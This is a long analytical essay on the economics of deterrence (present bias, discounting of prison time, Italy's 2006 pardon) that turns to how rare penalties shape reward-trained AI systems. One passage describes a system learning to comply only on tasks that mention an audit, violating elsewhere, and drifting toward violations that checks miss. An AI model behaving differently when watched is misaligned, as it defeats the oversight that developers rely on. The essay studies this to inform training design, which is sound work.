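Present bias also makes people change their minds. When the same person, with a β of 0.7, thinks about an opportunity that will arise next month, both the gain and the penalty lie in the future. Both are therefore reduced to 70 per cent, so the gain counts as 70 and the penalty as 84. The penalty is larger, so the person plans to comply. When the opportunity arrives, the gain is immediate and counts as the full 100, while the penalty still counts as 84, so the person breaks the rule.

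Steady discounting alone can't cause this reversal. Viewing a choice k periods earlier multiplies both the gain and the penalty by δ^k, so whichever is larger stays larger. In the example, the reversal occurs for any β below about 0.83. If β were 0.9, the penalty would feel like 108, and the person would keep to the plan.

McAdams (2011), in *Present Bias and Criminal Law*, argues that people like this give in to immediate temptations to offend, although they would not plan to take more distant opportunities. He writes that the authorities can use this bias to deter crime only by making its later downsides immediate or delaying its immediate benefits. If the proceeds of the violation also arrived later, the person in the example would compare 70 with 84 and comply.

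An immediate cost deters more than an equal increase in the expected later penalty. If a lock makes a theft more troublesome by an amount worth 17, the gain falls from 100 to 83, which is below the penalty's felt value of 84, and the person complies. Adding 17 to the expected later penalty instead would raise its felt value only to about 96, still less than the gain of 100. McAdams concludes that private crime prevention that imposes costs at the time of the crime is more efficient than the usual analysis implies. He also recommends arrests soon after the offence, which he considers an overlooked advantage of undercover operations.

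However, an immediate arrest is hard to combine with rare checks. Suppose the total expected penalty stays at 120, including the unpleasantness of the arrest. For the person to comply, the arrest must account for about 53 of that. At p = 0.5, the arrest must be as bad as losing 107, which is plausible. At p = 0.01, it must be as bad as losing 5,300, and at p = 0.0001, as bad as losing 530,000. Authorities can increase a fine to make up for a low p, but they can't make an arrest much worse.

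People who foresee their own lapses may want help avoiding them. When planning, the person in the example sees the later violation as a loss of 14, which is 70 per cent of the difference between 120 and 100, and would pay up to that much today to remove the opportunity. McAdams uses this to explain self-exclusion, in which people arrange to be kept away from a temptation, and some otherwise puzzling conditions of probation and parole.

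### Offenders who do and do not foresee their impulsiveness

*Inmate Assistance Programs* (Friehe and Mungan, 2024) models impulsive offenders who choose between a crime and a legal job. It sets δ to 1, so only the difference between now and later matters. Punishment comes later, so at the moment of choice an expected sanction of p × s counts as only β × p × s. If a crime pays 150 and the expected penalty is 120, a person with a β of 0.7 who plans ahead prefers any job that pays more than 30, but at the moment of choice the same person turns down every job that pays less than 66.

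In this model, β also reduces the weight that offenders give to the indirect consequences of a conviction, such as worse chances of finding work. An enforcer can't avoid this discounting by relying on reputational damage instead of a fine, because that damage also comes later.

Friehe and Mungan distinguish naive offenders, who believe they will not be present-biased in future, from sophisticated ones, who know they will be. In their model, prison programmes that improve self-control reduce reoffending, but their effect on first offences depends on the type of offender. Naive people foresee only the burden of taking part, so the programme makes conviction look worse and deters them more. Sophisticated people also expect to make better choices afterwards, which makes conviction look less bad and may encourage some of them to commit a first offence.

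In the model in *Behavioral Economics of Crime Rates and Punishment Levels* (Chiba and Leong, 2016), a higher probability of arrest can lead to more crimes when a person is forgetful and discounts hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounting means that they are more impatient over short delays than over long ones. Such a person may refrain from crime today to commit themselves to refraining later. The model shows that this reversal of the usual effect is possible, but it doesn't show that it is common.

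### Does faster punishment deter more?

*Celerity of punishment and deterrence* (Friehe and Miceli, 2023) examines how discounting and present bias affect the deterrent value of swift punishment. In the simple formula above, for a person with a δ of 0.74 and no present bias, the expected penalty feels like 66 when it is two years away, 89 when it is one year away, and 120 when it is immediate. For a person with a β of 0.7 and no steady discounting, it feels like 84 at either one year or two. Faster courts would deter this second person more only if the punishment came soon enough to feel like part of the present.

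The evidence that swift punishment deters better is weak. *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (2020) describes a controlled experiment that separately varied when people learned whether they would be punished and when the punishment took effect. Deterrence did not fall steadily as the delays grew, and the longest delay deterred as well as no delay.

Dread is a possible reason. *Dreading delayed punishment* (Jaynes and Wilson, 2022) suggests that people may prefer an immediate sanction to a delayed one because waiting for it is unpleasant. Discounting reduces the felt loss from a delayed punishment, but dread would add to it, and over a long wait the two effects could cancel out. However, dread depends on expecting the punishment. If only one violation in 10,000 is checked, a violator who does not know whether theirs was checked may have little to dread.

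Speeding tickets give a similar result outside the laboratory. In a 2024 study, Dušek and Traxler detected no robust difference between the effects of swift and delayed tickets on speeding. Swift tickets still had a large mechanical benefit, because drivers who slow down after getting a ticket do so sooner if it arrives sooner. Like their earlier study, this one measures specific deterrence, so it doesn't measure how much a driver deciding whether to speed discounts a fine that might arrive a month later.

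### Why long prison sentences add little

Discounting does change the terms of the swap when the enforcer makes a penalty more severe by making it longer. The additional years of a prison sentence come last, so a person who discounts the future gives them the least weight. If each year is equally unpleasant when it comes, a sentence of s years is as bad as

1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^(s−1) = (1 − δ^s) / (1 − δ)

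first years. As s grows, this approaches 1/(1 − δ) and never exceeds it. With a δ of 0.74, the limit is about 3.8 first years.

Suppose the first year in prison feels as bad as paying the fine of 240 in the first schedule, and the gain from a violation is still 100. The table shows the detection probability needed to deter the violation for sentences of different lengths.

| Sentence | Weight in first years (δ = 0.74) | Detection needed without discounting | Detection needed with discounting | Average years served per violation with discounting |
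|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 41.7% | 41.7% | 0.4 |
| 5 years | 3.0 | 8.3% | 13.9% | 0.7 |
| 10 years | 3.7 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 1.1 |
| 20 years | 3.8 | 2.1% | 10.9% | 2.2 |
| 50 years | 3.8 | 0.8% | 10.8% | 5.4 |

Without discounting, each violation leads to 0.4 years in prison on average, whatever the length of the sentence. With discounting, lengthening the sentence from 10 years to 50 saves almost nothing on detection and nearly quintuples the time served. No sentence deters this person if p is below about 10.8 per cent, because discounting limits the felt loss from prison, just as limited wealth limits the loss from a fine. At p = 0.01, even an endless sentence would produce an expected felt loss of only about 9.

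Present bias and a delay before the sentence begins weaken deterrence further. If the person also has a present-bias factor (β) of 0.7 and the sentence starts a year after the offence, the limit falls to about 2.0 first years and the lowest usable detection probability rises to about 21 per cent.

### What Italy's collective pardon revealed

The value of 0.74 comes from *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2016). At the end of July 2006, the Italian parliament passed a pardon to reduce prison overcrowding. It freed more than 20,000 people, over a third of all inmates, all with less than three years left to serve. Any of them convicted of a new crime would have to serve the pardoned time on top of the new sentence.

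Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for the same new crime, only because one had entered prison earlier. Mastrobuoni and Rivers followed the released prisoners for 17 months, during which about 22 per cent went back to prison. They compared people with similar original sentences, because judges give longer sentences to those who seem more likely to reoffend.

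The pardoned time would come after the new sentence, so people who discount the future should respond to it less when the new sentence is long. Mastrobuoni and Rivers used the length of each person's original sentence as a proxy for the length of the new one. For original sentences of less than a year, each additional month of pardoned time reduced reoffending by 1.46 percentage points. The reduction was 0.50 points for sentences of one to two years and almost zero for those above six years.

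Under a model of the decision to reoffend, this pattern implies an annual discount factor of 0.74, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.83. At that rate, doubling a five-year sentence makes it only 22 per cent worse to an offender, and doubling a ten-year sentence makes it 5 per cent worse. With a more conventional discount factor of 0.95, the increases would be 77 and 60 per cent.

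Estimated discount factors varied widely around the average. The estimate was 0.78 for Italians and 0.66 for foreigners, who may also have understood the terms of the pardon less well. It was 0.92 for people convicted of organising prostitution, which Mastrobuoni and Rivers point out is a kind of business. In the prison example, the lowest usable detection probability would be about 3 per cent for someone with a factor of 0.92 and about 14 per cent for someone with 0.66.

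Mastrobuoni and Rivers also consider whether people with less pardoned time may have reoffended more because they had spent longer in prison and learned more about crime there. If prisoners learn most early in their stay, the last months of pardoned time should have the largest effect, but Mastrobuoni and Rivers find that the first months did.

Mastrobuoni and Rivers's estimate depends on the assumption that later years in prison are as unpleasant as earlier ones. If prisoners get used to prison, later years will deter less even without discounting, and the data cannot separate the two causes. Mastrobuoni and Rivers cite studies that found no link between time served and prisoners' well-being. They add that the distinction may not matter to policymakers, since later years deter less in either case.

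Memories of prison also complicate the result. Ulen and McAdams describe experiments in which people remembered the worst moment and the end of an unpleasant experience but paid little attention to its length. They infer that former prisoners will not fully remember how long they suffered. Everyone in the Italian data had been in prison, so some of what looks like discounting might be this kind of forgetting. People who have never been to prison could fear a long sentence more than former prisoners do.

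The pardon also provides little evidence about present bias. Almost nobody in the data faced a very short sentence, and without such cases a low β cannot be distinguished from a general indifference to prison. Mastrobuoni and Rivers tried a hyperbolic discount curve, but it fitted the data less well than steady discounting, and its estimate was very imprecise. They could not rule out strong impatience over very short periods.

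A rule of the pardon might also have affected the estimate. Released prisoners had to serve the pardoned time only if their new sentence was at least two years, and about a third of them had original sentences under two years. Mastrobuoni and Rivers dealt with this in three ways and obtained discount factors between 0.66 and 0.77.

### Other evidence on long sentences

Young offenders may discount much more heavily. In *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, Lee and McCrary compared arrests just before and just after people's eighteenth birthdays, when courts start treating them as adults and sentences become longer. Offending hardly fell. According to Mastrobuoni and Rivers, so small a fall fits only annual discount factors of 0.022 or less, though Lee and McCrary could not rule out higher ones statistically. At 0.022, everything after the first year of a sentence would add almost nothing to its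 deterrent effect.

An 18-year-old may not know that the penalties have risen, which could explain part of this result. The pardoned Italians were 38 years old on average, had all served time and had a strong reason to know the terms of their release. Differences in patience therefore don't explain the whole gap between the two estimates.

Discounting may also explain why an added year of prison seems to deter more under some policies than others. Mastrobuoni and Rivers compare the pardon with American "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences on repeat offenders. Both reduced reoffending by about 17 per cent, but the pardon lengthened the expected sentence by 37 per cent and the three-strikes law by 313 per cent, so the American policy seems far less effective per added year. When later years are discounted at the Italian rate, the pardon increased the felt loss from prison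 by 18 per cent and the three-strikes law by 24 per cent, so the two policies' effects are much closer in proportion to that loss.

### When the longest sentence is still the cheapest

The enforcer's best choice of sentence depends on how the cost of prisons changes. In *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, Polinsky and Shavell (1999) start with a four-year sentence and a 30 per cent chance of detection, so that violators serve 1.2 years on average. They then lengthen the sentence to five years and work out how far the authorities can reduce detection without weakening deterrence, which depends on how suffering grows with the length of the sentence.

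| How bad prison is for the offender | Detection needed with five years | Average years served |
|---|---|---|
| Every year is equally bad | 24% | 1.20 |
| Total suffering is the square of the number of years | 19.2% | 0.96 |
| The first year counts as 200 and each later year as 10 | 28.75% | 1.44 |
| Every year is equally bad, but the offender discounts at 40 per cent a year | 27.26% | 1.36 |

Without discounting, the longest possible sentence is best unless the early years in prison are the worst, as already described for different attitudes to risk. Discounting has the same effect as making the early years worse. When longer sentences replace detection, offenders then serve more time on average, and the added cost of prisons may exceed the saving on detection.

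But the state also pays for the additional years later, so it discounts their cost too. Suppose a year in prison costs $30,000 and the state discounts future costs at 5 per cent a year, while offenders discount at 40 per cent. The longer sentence raises the expected cost of prison from $33,509 to $37,177 per violation. If the rates are reversed, the longer sentence lowers it from $23,300 to $21,002. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the longest sentence remains optimal if offenders discount at the same rate as the state or a lower one. If offenders discount at a higher rate, a shorter sentence may be better.

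They consider the higher rate more plausible for offenders, and the Italian estimate supports them, since a discount factor of 0.74 corresponds to a rate of about 35 per cent a year. In one of their examples, offenders discount at 20 per cent and the state at 5 per cent. The best policy is then a 10-year sentence with a 4 per cent chance of detection, although the authorities could impose 30 years. The example's costs and benefits are illustrative, so the figures are not a recommendation.

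Even when the longest sentence is the cheapest, the enforcer can't cut p towards zero. Equal discount rates keep prison costs from rising, but they don't make the offender give any more weight to the last years of a sentence.

### Why impatience can look like risk seeking

Someone with a discount factor of 0.74 would rather toss a coin between 8 and 12 years in prison than serve 10 years for certain. If the first year in prison counts as 1, the coin toss averages 3.62 and the certain sentence comes to 3.66. Polinsky and Shavell call this person risk preferring in imprisonment, and like other risk seekers, he or she responds more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. The preference comes entirely from impatience, so the same person may dislike every gamble over money.

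In *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences*, Mungan and Klick show that discounting can have this effect even if it plays no part in how bad prison feels. They imagine a thief who buries the loot, is caught and digs it up after serving a sentence. If u(m) is the value of enjoying the loot m at once and y(s) is the suffering from a sentence of s years, the theft is worthwhile when

p × [δ^s × u(m) − y(s)] + (1 − p) × u(m) > 0.

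A convicted thief therefore loses y(s) plus a share 1 − δ^s of the loot's value. With a δ of 0.74, a five-year wait reduces that value by 78 per cent and a ten-year wait by 95 per cent. Doubling the chance of conviction doubles the expected loss from waiting, but doubling the sentence from five years to ten increases it by only 22 per cent.

The curvature of u does not affect this comparison, so the thief can be risk averse about money. If the suffering y(s) grows in proportion to the sentence, the thief always responds more to certainty than to severity. This can remain true if y(s) grows slightly faster than proportionally, which would make the thief risk averse about prison as well. Discounting, like stigma and the confiscation of gains, can therefore make people who are not risk seeking respond more to certainty than to severity.

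The argument applies only when the offender keeps the proceeds but can't use them until the sentence ends. It doesn't cover an assault, or a theft whose proceeds the police recover.

Discounting cannot explain why people respond more strongly to certainty than to severity when the penalty is a fine, because delay weakens the effects of the probability p and the fine f equally. The prisoners in Block and Gerety's experiment faced monetary penalties, so their stronger response to certainty needs a different explanation. For example, they may have felt losses that grew more slowly than the fine, or they may have misjudged the odds.

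## What does a rarely sampled penalty do to a system trained by reward?

Probability weighting, reliance on a few remembered occasions and present bias describe how people weigh a penalty when they make a decision. A system trained by reward does not have to weigh penalties when it acts, so a penalty's effect depends on how the training algorithm handles a very low score that rarely occurs.

### How the training update treats a penalty

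The most widely used algorithms for training language models on rewards are policy-gradient methods. A policy sets how likely a system is to take each possible action. These methods make each sampled action more or less likely depending on its score.

In the simplest case, the system can only comply or violate. Complying scores 0. Violating scores 100, minus the fine f if the enforcer checks. The system violates with probability q, which depends on one adjustable number z:

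q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A higher z means more violations. After each attempt, the algorithm changes z by

step size × (R − b) × d.

Here R is the reward and b is a baseline, often an average of recent rewards. The factor d measures how the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes with z. It is 1 − q for a violation and −q for compliance, so a high score for violating raises z and a low score reduces it. A fixed baseline doesn't affect the average update. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) explains that the baseline is used to reduce the variance of the updates. In the example, b is zero.

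The table shows the updates for a system that violates half the time, before multiplying by the step size.

| Detection probability | Severity | Update after an unchecked violation | Update after a checked violation | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 240 | +50 | −70 | −5 |
| 0.01 | 12,000 | +50 | −5,950 | −5 |
| 0.0001 | 1,200,000 | +50 | −599,950 | −5 |

Compliant attempts score 0 and leave z unchanged. The average update is q × (1 − q) × (100 − p × f), which is also the slope of the expected reward as z changes. The average update depends on p and f only through their product.

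With unlimited samples and small steps, training follows this average, and all three schedules reduce violations at the same speed. Training is therefore risk neutral, with no equivalent of a curved utility function or a weighting function, and the Becker swap works perfectly. The same holds approximately for language models, where an action is a whole written response. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes three common algorithms, PPO, RLOO and GRPO, as maximising expected reward. Developers often add a term that keeps the model close to its original version, but it depends only on the policy, so it doesn't favour any of the three schedules.

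This result assumes that checked attempts look like unchecked ones. Suppose the enforcer checks 1 per cent of attempts, exactly those in which the task mentions an audit. Violating then loses 11,900 when checked and gains 100 otherwise. A system that can tell the difference will learn to comply in the 1 per cent of cases that mention an audit and violate in the rest, and a larger fine won't change that. Training also shifts the system towards any kinds of violation that the checks always miss.

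### What a limited number of attempts shows

Real training uses a finite number of attempts, and a rare penalty makes their average unreliable. The variance of the net result of one violation is

p × (1 − p) × f² = 120² × (1 − p) / p

when the expected penalty is 120. For small p, this grows roughly as 1/p. Dividing the variance by the square of the desired standard error, which is the typical size of the error in an estimated average, gives the number of violations needed.

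| Detection probability | Standard deviation of one result | Violations needed for a standard error of 10 | Checks on those violations | Chance that 1,000 violations include no penalty | Chance that 1,000 violations show a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 144 | 72 | practically zero | below one in a million |
| 0.01 | 1,194 | 14,256 | 143 | 0.004% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 11,999 | 1.44 million | 144 | 90% | 90% |

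A standard error of 10 is not very demanding, since it is half the size of the average, −20, that has to be distinguished from zero. At p = 0.01, 1,000 violations almost always include some penalties, but a third of the time there are too few penalties to outweigh the gains.

The fifth column uses the formula (1 − p)^n for the chance that n violations include no penalty. At p = 0.0001, a 95 per cent chance of at least one penalty requires about 30,000 violations. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to rare successes in training language models.

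In 90 per cent of training runs with 1,000 violations, there is no penalty and violating earns an average of +100. In another 9 per cent, there is exactly one penalty and the average is −1,100. The average over all possible runs is still −20, so the estimate is statistically unbiased. But developers may train a system only once, and no single run produces an average close to −20.

Each unpunished violation makes the next more likely. If the system starts by violating half the time and the step size is 0.001, roughly 100 unpunished violations raise the violation rate q to 90 per cent, and roughly 1,000 raise it to 99 per cent. At p = 0.01, the chance of getting through the first 100 violations without a penalty is 37 per cent. At p = 0.0001, the chance of getting through the first 1,000 is 90 per cent. A single penalty of 1,200,000 would then bring the system to almost complete compliance,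 but most runs of this length don't include one.

Using the average reward of the batch as a baseline doesn't help. If half the attempts in a batch are violations and none is penalized, the average reward is 50. Complying then earns less than the average, so the algorithm makes it less likely.

The table's fourth column shows that rarer checks don't save the enforcer money during training, because the algorithm needs at least as many checked violations to learn from when p is lower. It takes 72 checks at p = 0.5 and about 144 at the two lower probabilities. If each check costs 10, checking costs 720 at p = 0.5 and about 1,440 at the lowest probability, which also requires 10,000 times as many violations.

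The saving returns if the developer would run very many attempts anyway, for example to teach the system other skills. With 1.44 million violations in the training data, checking half of them would cost 7.2 million, while checking 144 would still give a standard error of 10. Rare checks therefore suit very long training runs, if the developer can tolerate the violations during training.

### A limit that severity cannot overcome

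A rare penalty has a low signal-to-noise ratio. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, prove an upper bound on this ratio for rare rewards. They define the ratio, for any given direction of the update, as one attempt's average contribution divided by the root mean square of that contribution. If the reward is zero except when an event of probability e occurs, the ratio is at most √e.

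The proof is short. Let Z be the contribution of one attempt. Since Z is zero unless the event occurs, its average is e times its average when the event occurs, and the average of Z² is e times the corresponding average of Z². Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives

√e × |average of Z given the event| / √(average of Z² given the event).

An average can never exceed the root mean square of the same numbers, so the fraction after √e is at most 1.

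Song and colleagues were considering rare successes, such as a model that seldom solves a problem, but their proof doesn't require a positive reward, so the bound also holds for the penalty part of the reward. Here the event is a violation that the enforcer checks, which has probability q × p. For a system that violates half the time, the limits under the three schedules are 0.5, 0.071 and 0.0071. The severity f doesn't appear in the bound because a larger penalty increases the signal and the noise by the same factor.

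The bound doesn't apply to the whole reward, because every violation also brings a gain of 100, so the reward isn't zero outside the rare event. In the running example, including the gain lowers the ratios to 0.12, 0.012 and 0.0012, because it cancels 100 of the expected penalty of 120 but removes almost none of the noise. If the gain were much larger than the expected penalty, the ratio could be high, but the signal would then push the system towards violating.

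Song and colleagues conclude from their bound that finding the right direction for an update takes on the order of 1/e attempts. The inequality they use shows how many attempts are enough, but not how many are necessary. For a rare reward taken alone, a simpler argument shows that a number of this order is also necessary. If the reward never occurs in the sample, the estimated update is zero and has no direction, and the algorithm needs about 3/e attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one occurrence.

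*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) derives a similar square-root rule for tasks with several steps that earn a reward only if every step succeeds. The ratio grows only with the square root of the number of attempts averaged, a factor that also appears in a bound in *RAGEN-2* (2026). When the ratio is close to zero, a single update is expected to bring almost no improvement, according to *SPEED-RL* (2025).

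Missing a rare penalty does more harm to training than missing a rare reward. If a model fails at every attempt and all its scores are zero, an algorithm that compares the scores with each other makes no change, as *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* and *SPEED-RL* both point out. Training stalls, but the policy gets no worse. When a batch misses a rare penalty, the violations score high, and the algorithm shifts the policy toward them.

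More severe penalties help up to a point. The next table shows how many violations it takes for the standard error to fall to the size of the average result. An algorithm needs at least roughly that many to tell a loss from a profit.

| Detection probability | Severity as in the schedule | Severity ten times higher | Severity without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | about 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3,564 | 118 | 99 |
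| 0.0001 | 360,000 | 11,900 | 9,999 |

In the first column of results, the expected penalty barely exceeds the gain, so a small error hides the difference. A penalty ten times as large changes the average result from −20 to −1,100, and far fewer violations are enough to reveal the loss. Increasing the penalty further achieves almost nothing, because the algorithm still has to sample it, which takes about 1/p violations on average. At p = 0.0001, the penalty would not occur in nine in ten runs of 1,000 violations, whether it was 1,200,000 or 12 billion.

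Many training set-ups also cap severity by clipping the reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives an example reward that subtracts 0.3 for repetitive reasoning and 0.5 for a badly formatted answer but cannot fall below zero in total. Normalising rewards within a group, as GRPO does, can have a similar effect. If 15 of 16 attempts score 100 and the other incurs a penalty, dividing by the standard deviation gives that attempt a normalised score of about −3.9, whether the penalty was 12,000 or 12 million.

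A single penalty also gives little information about what went wrong. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when only one response in a group succeeds, the part of the update that comes from successes depends entirely on that response. The same is true of a lone penalised response. The algorithm makes everything in it less likely, including wording and steps unrelated to the violation, and only further examples would separate the violation from the rest. Song and colleagues propose adding written criticism to the reward, which gives the model more information about each mistake. An enforcer could do this too, but would still have to check the attempt first.

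### The same result as neglect, for a different reason

If a system has trained on 1,000 violations and none was penalized, a higher fine has no effect on it, just as it has no effect on a person who treats a one-in-10,000 chance as zero. But the person knows the probability and disregards it, whereas the training algorithm would give a penalty its full weight if one occurred, and none has.

The system is more like people who learn from a few past occasions than people who ignore any probability below a fixed threshold, although the problem can arise even if the system doesn't forget older occasions or favour recent ones. A run with n violations will probably never encounter a penalty whose probability is well below 1/n. The system's threshold therefore depends on the length of training, and is ten times lower with ten times as many violations, whereas a person who ignores any probability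 below 0.001 may keep doing so however many decisions they make.

A person might take a small probability seriously if it is made more vivid or if many decisions are grouped together. Neither remedy has an equivalent in the two-action example, where the only options are more attempts, more checks, or checks aimed at the attempts most likely to be violations.

A penalty can also affect behaviour that the enforcer never checked. A language model's responses share parameters, so penalising one kind of violation may reduce similar ones. If an enforcer often checks minor violations and rarely checks serious ones, the penalties for minor violations may also reduce serious ones somewhat. The two-action example leaves this out, so it probably overstates how many samples a language model needs when its violations resemble each other. But the effects of rewards also carry over, so an unpunished violation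 can make similar ones more likely.

### Why the last violations are the hardest to remove

A penalty occurs in a share q × p of all attempts, so it becomes rarer as the system violates less. If p is 0.01, a system that violates half the time is penalised in one attempt in 200. When violations have fallen to 1 per cent, it is penalised in one attempt in 10,000, or one in a million if p is 0.0001. The average update also shrinks as violations fall, from −5 to about −0.2.

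As violations become rarer, the system therefore receives fewer penalties to learn from. Even at p = 1, each further reduction in violations takes longer than the one before, and a low p multiplies the delay. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) finds a similar slowdown for tasks that a model either passes or fails. The size of the update is at most proportional to √(s × (1 − s)), where s is the chance of success, so it approaches zero when almost every attempt succeeds. Unpunished violations also become rarer, which slows any drift back towards violating but doesn't prevent it.

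In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) study rare bad outputs with low rewards, whereas most recent work on rare signals in language-model training concerns rare successes. They point out that a model may answer billions of queries after its release, so a fault that occurs once in a million responses can still do a lot of harm. Standard training directly reduces the probability of such an output only if the model produces it during training. Otherwise, the probability falls only when other outputs become more likely or when training against similar outputs generalizes to it.

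Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with a small language model, DistilGPT2, which had to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or parts of words). A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They counted a continuation as bad if it contained anything on a hand-picked list of mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the total probability of a bad continuation exactly instead of estimating it from samples. RLOO and PPO reduced that probability quickly at first but then made little further progress.

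Their own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce low-reward outputs that the first model might plausibly give, then directly reduces the first model's probability of giving them. In the toy experiment, this made a bad continuation far less likely than standard training did. The average reward was nearly identical, so a developer who looked only at that would not have noticed any difference.

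In some of their comparison runs, Zhao and colleagues kept the ordinary sampling but changed the reward to penalise low-scoring outputs more heavily. They used two larger models, with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, and 20,000 prompts, some of them designed to provoke bad responses. When the aim was a very low rate of bad outputs, RePULSe, which looks for such outputs, gave a better trade-off between that rate and average performance than the runs with harsher penalties. It did so with the same total number of samples and half as many updates to the model.

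This evidence is limited because the models are tiny by current standards, their responses were at most 100 tokens long, and Zhao and colleagues inspected examples to choose the reward below which a response counted as bad. They also expect the method to compare less well with standard training when the model is still improving quickly, because having half as many updates would then be a greater handicap.

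The reward model in these experiments scored every output, so the detection probability was effectively 1 for any output it recognised as bad, and only the bad outputs were rare. Rare checks would also make bad outputs harder to find, because RePULSe's second model learns what to look for from low scores. If the enforcer checks one violation in 10,000, the other 9,999 score well, and the search has almost nothing to guide it. Producing more violations for training helps only if the enforcer also checks them.

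### Earlier experiments with rare failures and rare rewards

Engineers met the same problem before they trained language models this way. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a maker of self-driving cars for whom one accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that its cars crash less often than once in 100 million miles, the carmaker would have to drive them at least that far. The arithmetic is the same as in the third schedule, with an even smaller p and a larger f.

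Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it from random starting positions would take more than 300,000 episodes, more than the training took, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single fall. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the agent using random starts, 36 never fell, so the tests could not show which of those 36 was safest.

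They then trained a program to predict falls, using data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. With its help they found a fall after a median of 33 episodes instead of 110,000. The method works only if the weaker versions fail in ways related to how the final one fails. An enforcer might similarly use the penalties from early in training, when violations were common, to decide which later attempts to check.

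Deliberately choosing difficult cases exaggerates how often the agent fails, so Uesato and colleagues reweighted each case by how often it would normally arise. This corrects the average but does not alone reduce the variance, which can become very large if the program underestimates the likelihood of some kinds of failure. In their humanoid experiment, the program was good enough for the method to work well. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

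These tests used finished agents, so they don't directly show how rare failures affect training. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, André and colleagues, 2021) studied training itself, but with rare rewards. A simulated agent met a series of potential partners, only some of whom would ever cooperate, and had to learn how much to invest and which partners to accept. Each episode ended with the first agreement, and all other meetings scored zero.

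Ecoffet and colleagues compared PPO with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that tries out a population of policies and moves towards those that score best over a whole episode. The two performed similarly when every partner was a potential cooperator. As cooperators became rarer, PPO did significantly worse, while CMA-ES was unaffected.

The design of the experiment makes it doubtful that evolution strategies could make rare, severe penalties effective. When cooperators were rarer, Ecoffet and colleagues made the episodes proportionally longer, so that the agent could expect to meet about 100 of them in a full-length episode. CMA-ES therefore had the same amount of useful evidence about each policy however rare the cooperators were. An enforcer who cuts p without lengthening the training gives the system less of this evidence.

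CMA-ES also ranks policies by their scores and ignores the gaps between them. Suppose it tried each policy on ten attempts at p = 0.01. A policy that always violated would avoid the fine on all ten attempts 90 per cent of the time and rank above one that always complied. The rest of the time it would rank below, whether the fine was 12,000 or 12 million.

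## Can such training produce anything like risk aversion or present bias?

Training to maximise average reward is risk neutral, but a single training run can still produce behaviour that looks strongly risk averse. A system that receives a severe penalty early in training may stop violating altogether, even if violating would bring more reward on average. Many training methods also give less weight to later rewards, much as impatient people do.

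### How one penalty can stop a learner from trying again

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold lids too. Learners repeat what has worked, so they keep gathering evidence about options that seem good, which corrects overestimates. When they underestimate an option, they stop trying it and the mistake remains.

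A very simple learner is enough to produce the effect. It keeps a running value for each option and updates that value each time it tries the option:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value).

It then picks the option with the higher value. Let the learning rate be 0.1 and the detection probability 0.01. As before, complying gives 0 and violating gains 100, but the fine is only 8,000. Violating then yields 20 on average, so a risk-neutral learner given the true odds would always violate.

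As long as no penalty arrives, the value of violating climbs towards 100. The first penalty brings an outcome of −7,900, which lowers the value to 90 − 790, or −700, so complying now looks better. A learner that never experiments will then comply forever, because complying doesn't change the value it has learned for violating.

Suppose instead that 1 per cent of the learner's choices are random violations. Each unpunished violation closes a tenth of the gap between the current value and 100, so the value takes 20 violations, or about 2,000 decisions, to rise back above zero. The learner then violates freely until the next penalty, which arrives after about 100 violations on average. It therefore complies more than 90 per cent of the time, forgoing an average gain of 20 each time, and an observer might well call it risk averse.

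A more severe penalty prolongs the avoidance, but much less than proportionally. Recovery takes 24 unpunished violations after a fine of 12,000 and 68 after a fine of 1,200,000, so a fine 100 times as large makes recovery less than three times as long.

Policy-gradient systems needn't keep running values, but a large penalty can trap them in a similar way. With the step size of 0.001 used earlier, one fine of 12,000 cuts the violation rate of a system that violates half the time to about 0.3 per cent. Undoing this would take roughly 70 unpunished violations, and because the system now rarely violates, those would take about 4,000 attempts. After a fine of 1,200,000, the system would in practice never violate again. Developers who clip rewards or limit the size of updates prevent such jumps, and so lose this lasting deterrent effect.

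### When the learner only tries the option less often

The effect doesn't require complete avoidance. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries an option twice, then tries it ten more times if those two outcomes average more than zero and only once more otherwise. The outcomes follow a bell curve with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

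The learner's final estimate is −0.14 on average, and about 59 per cent of learners end up with a negative estimate. Learners who start well see ten more outcomes after the first two, which dilute their early good luck, while those who start badly see only one more, so their bad luck remains in the estimate. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the outcomes, and is −0.71 when the standard deviation is 5.

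Denrell also considers more careful learners, Bayesians who start from a correct prior belief and allow for the size of their sample. Their beliefs are right on average, but most of them still underestimate the option when distributions are bell-shaped. The bias in simple averages disappears as the number of samples grows.

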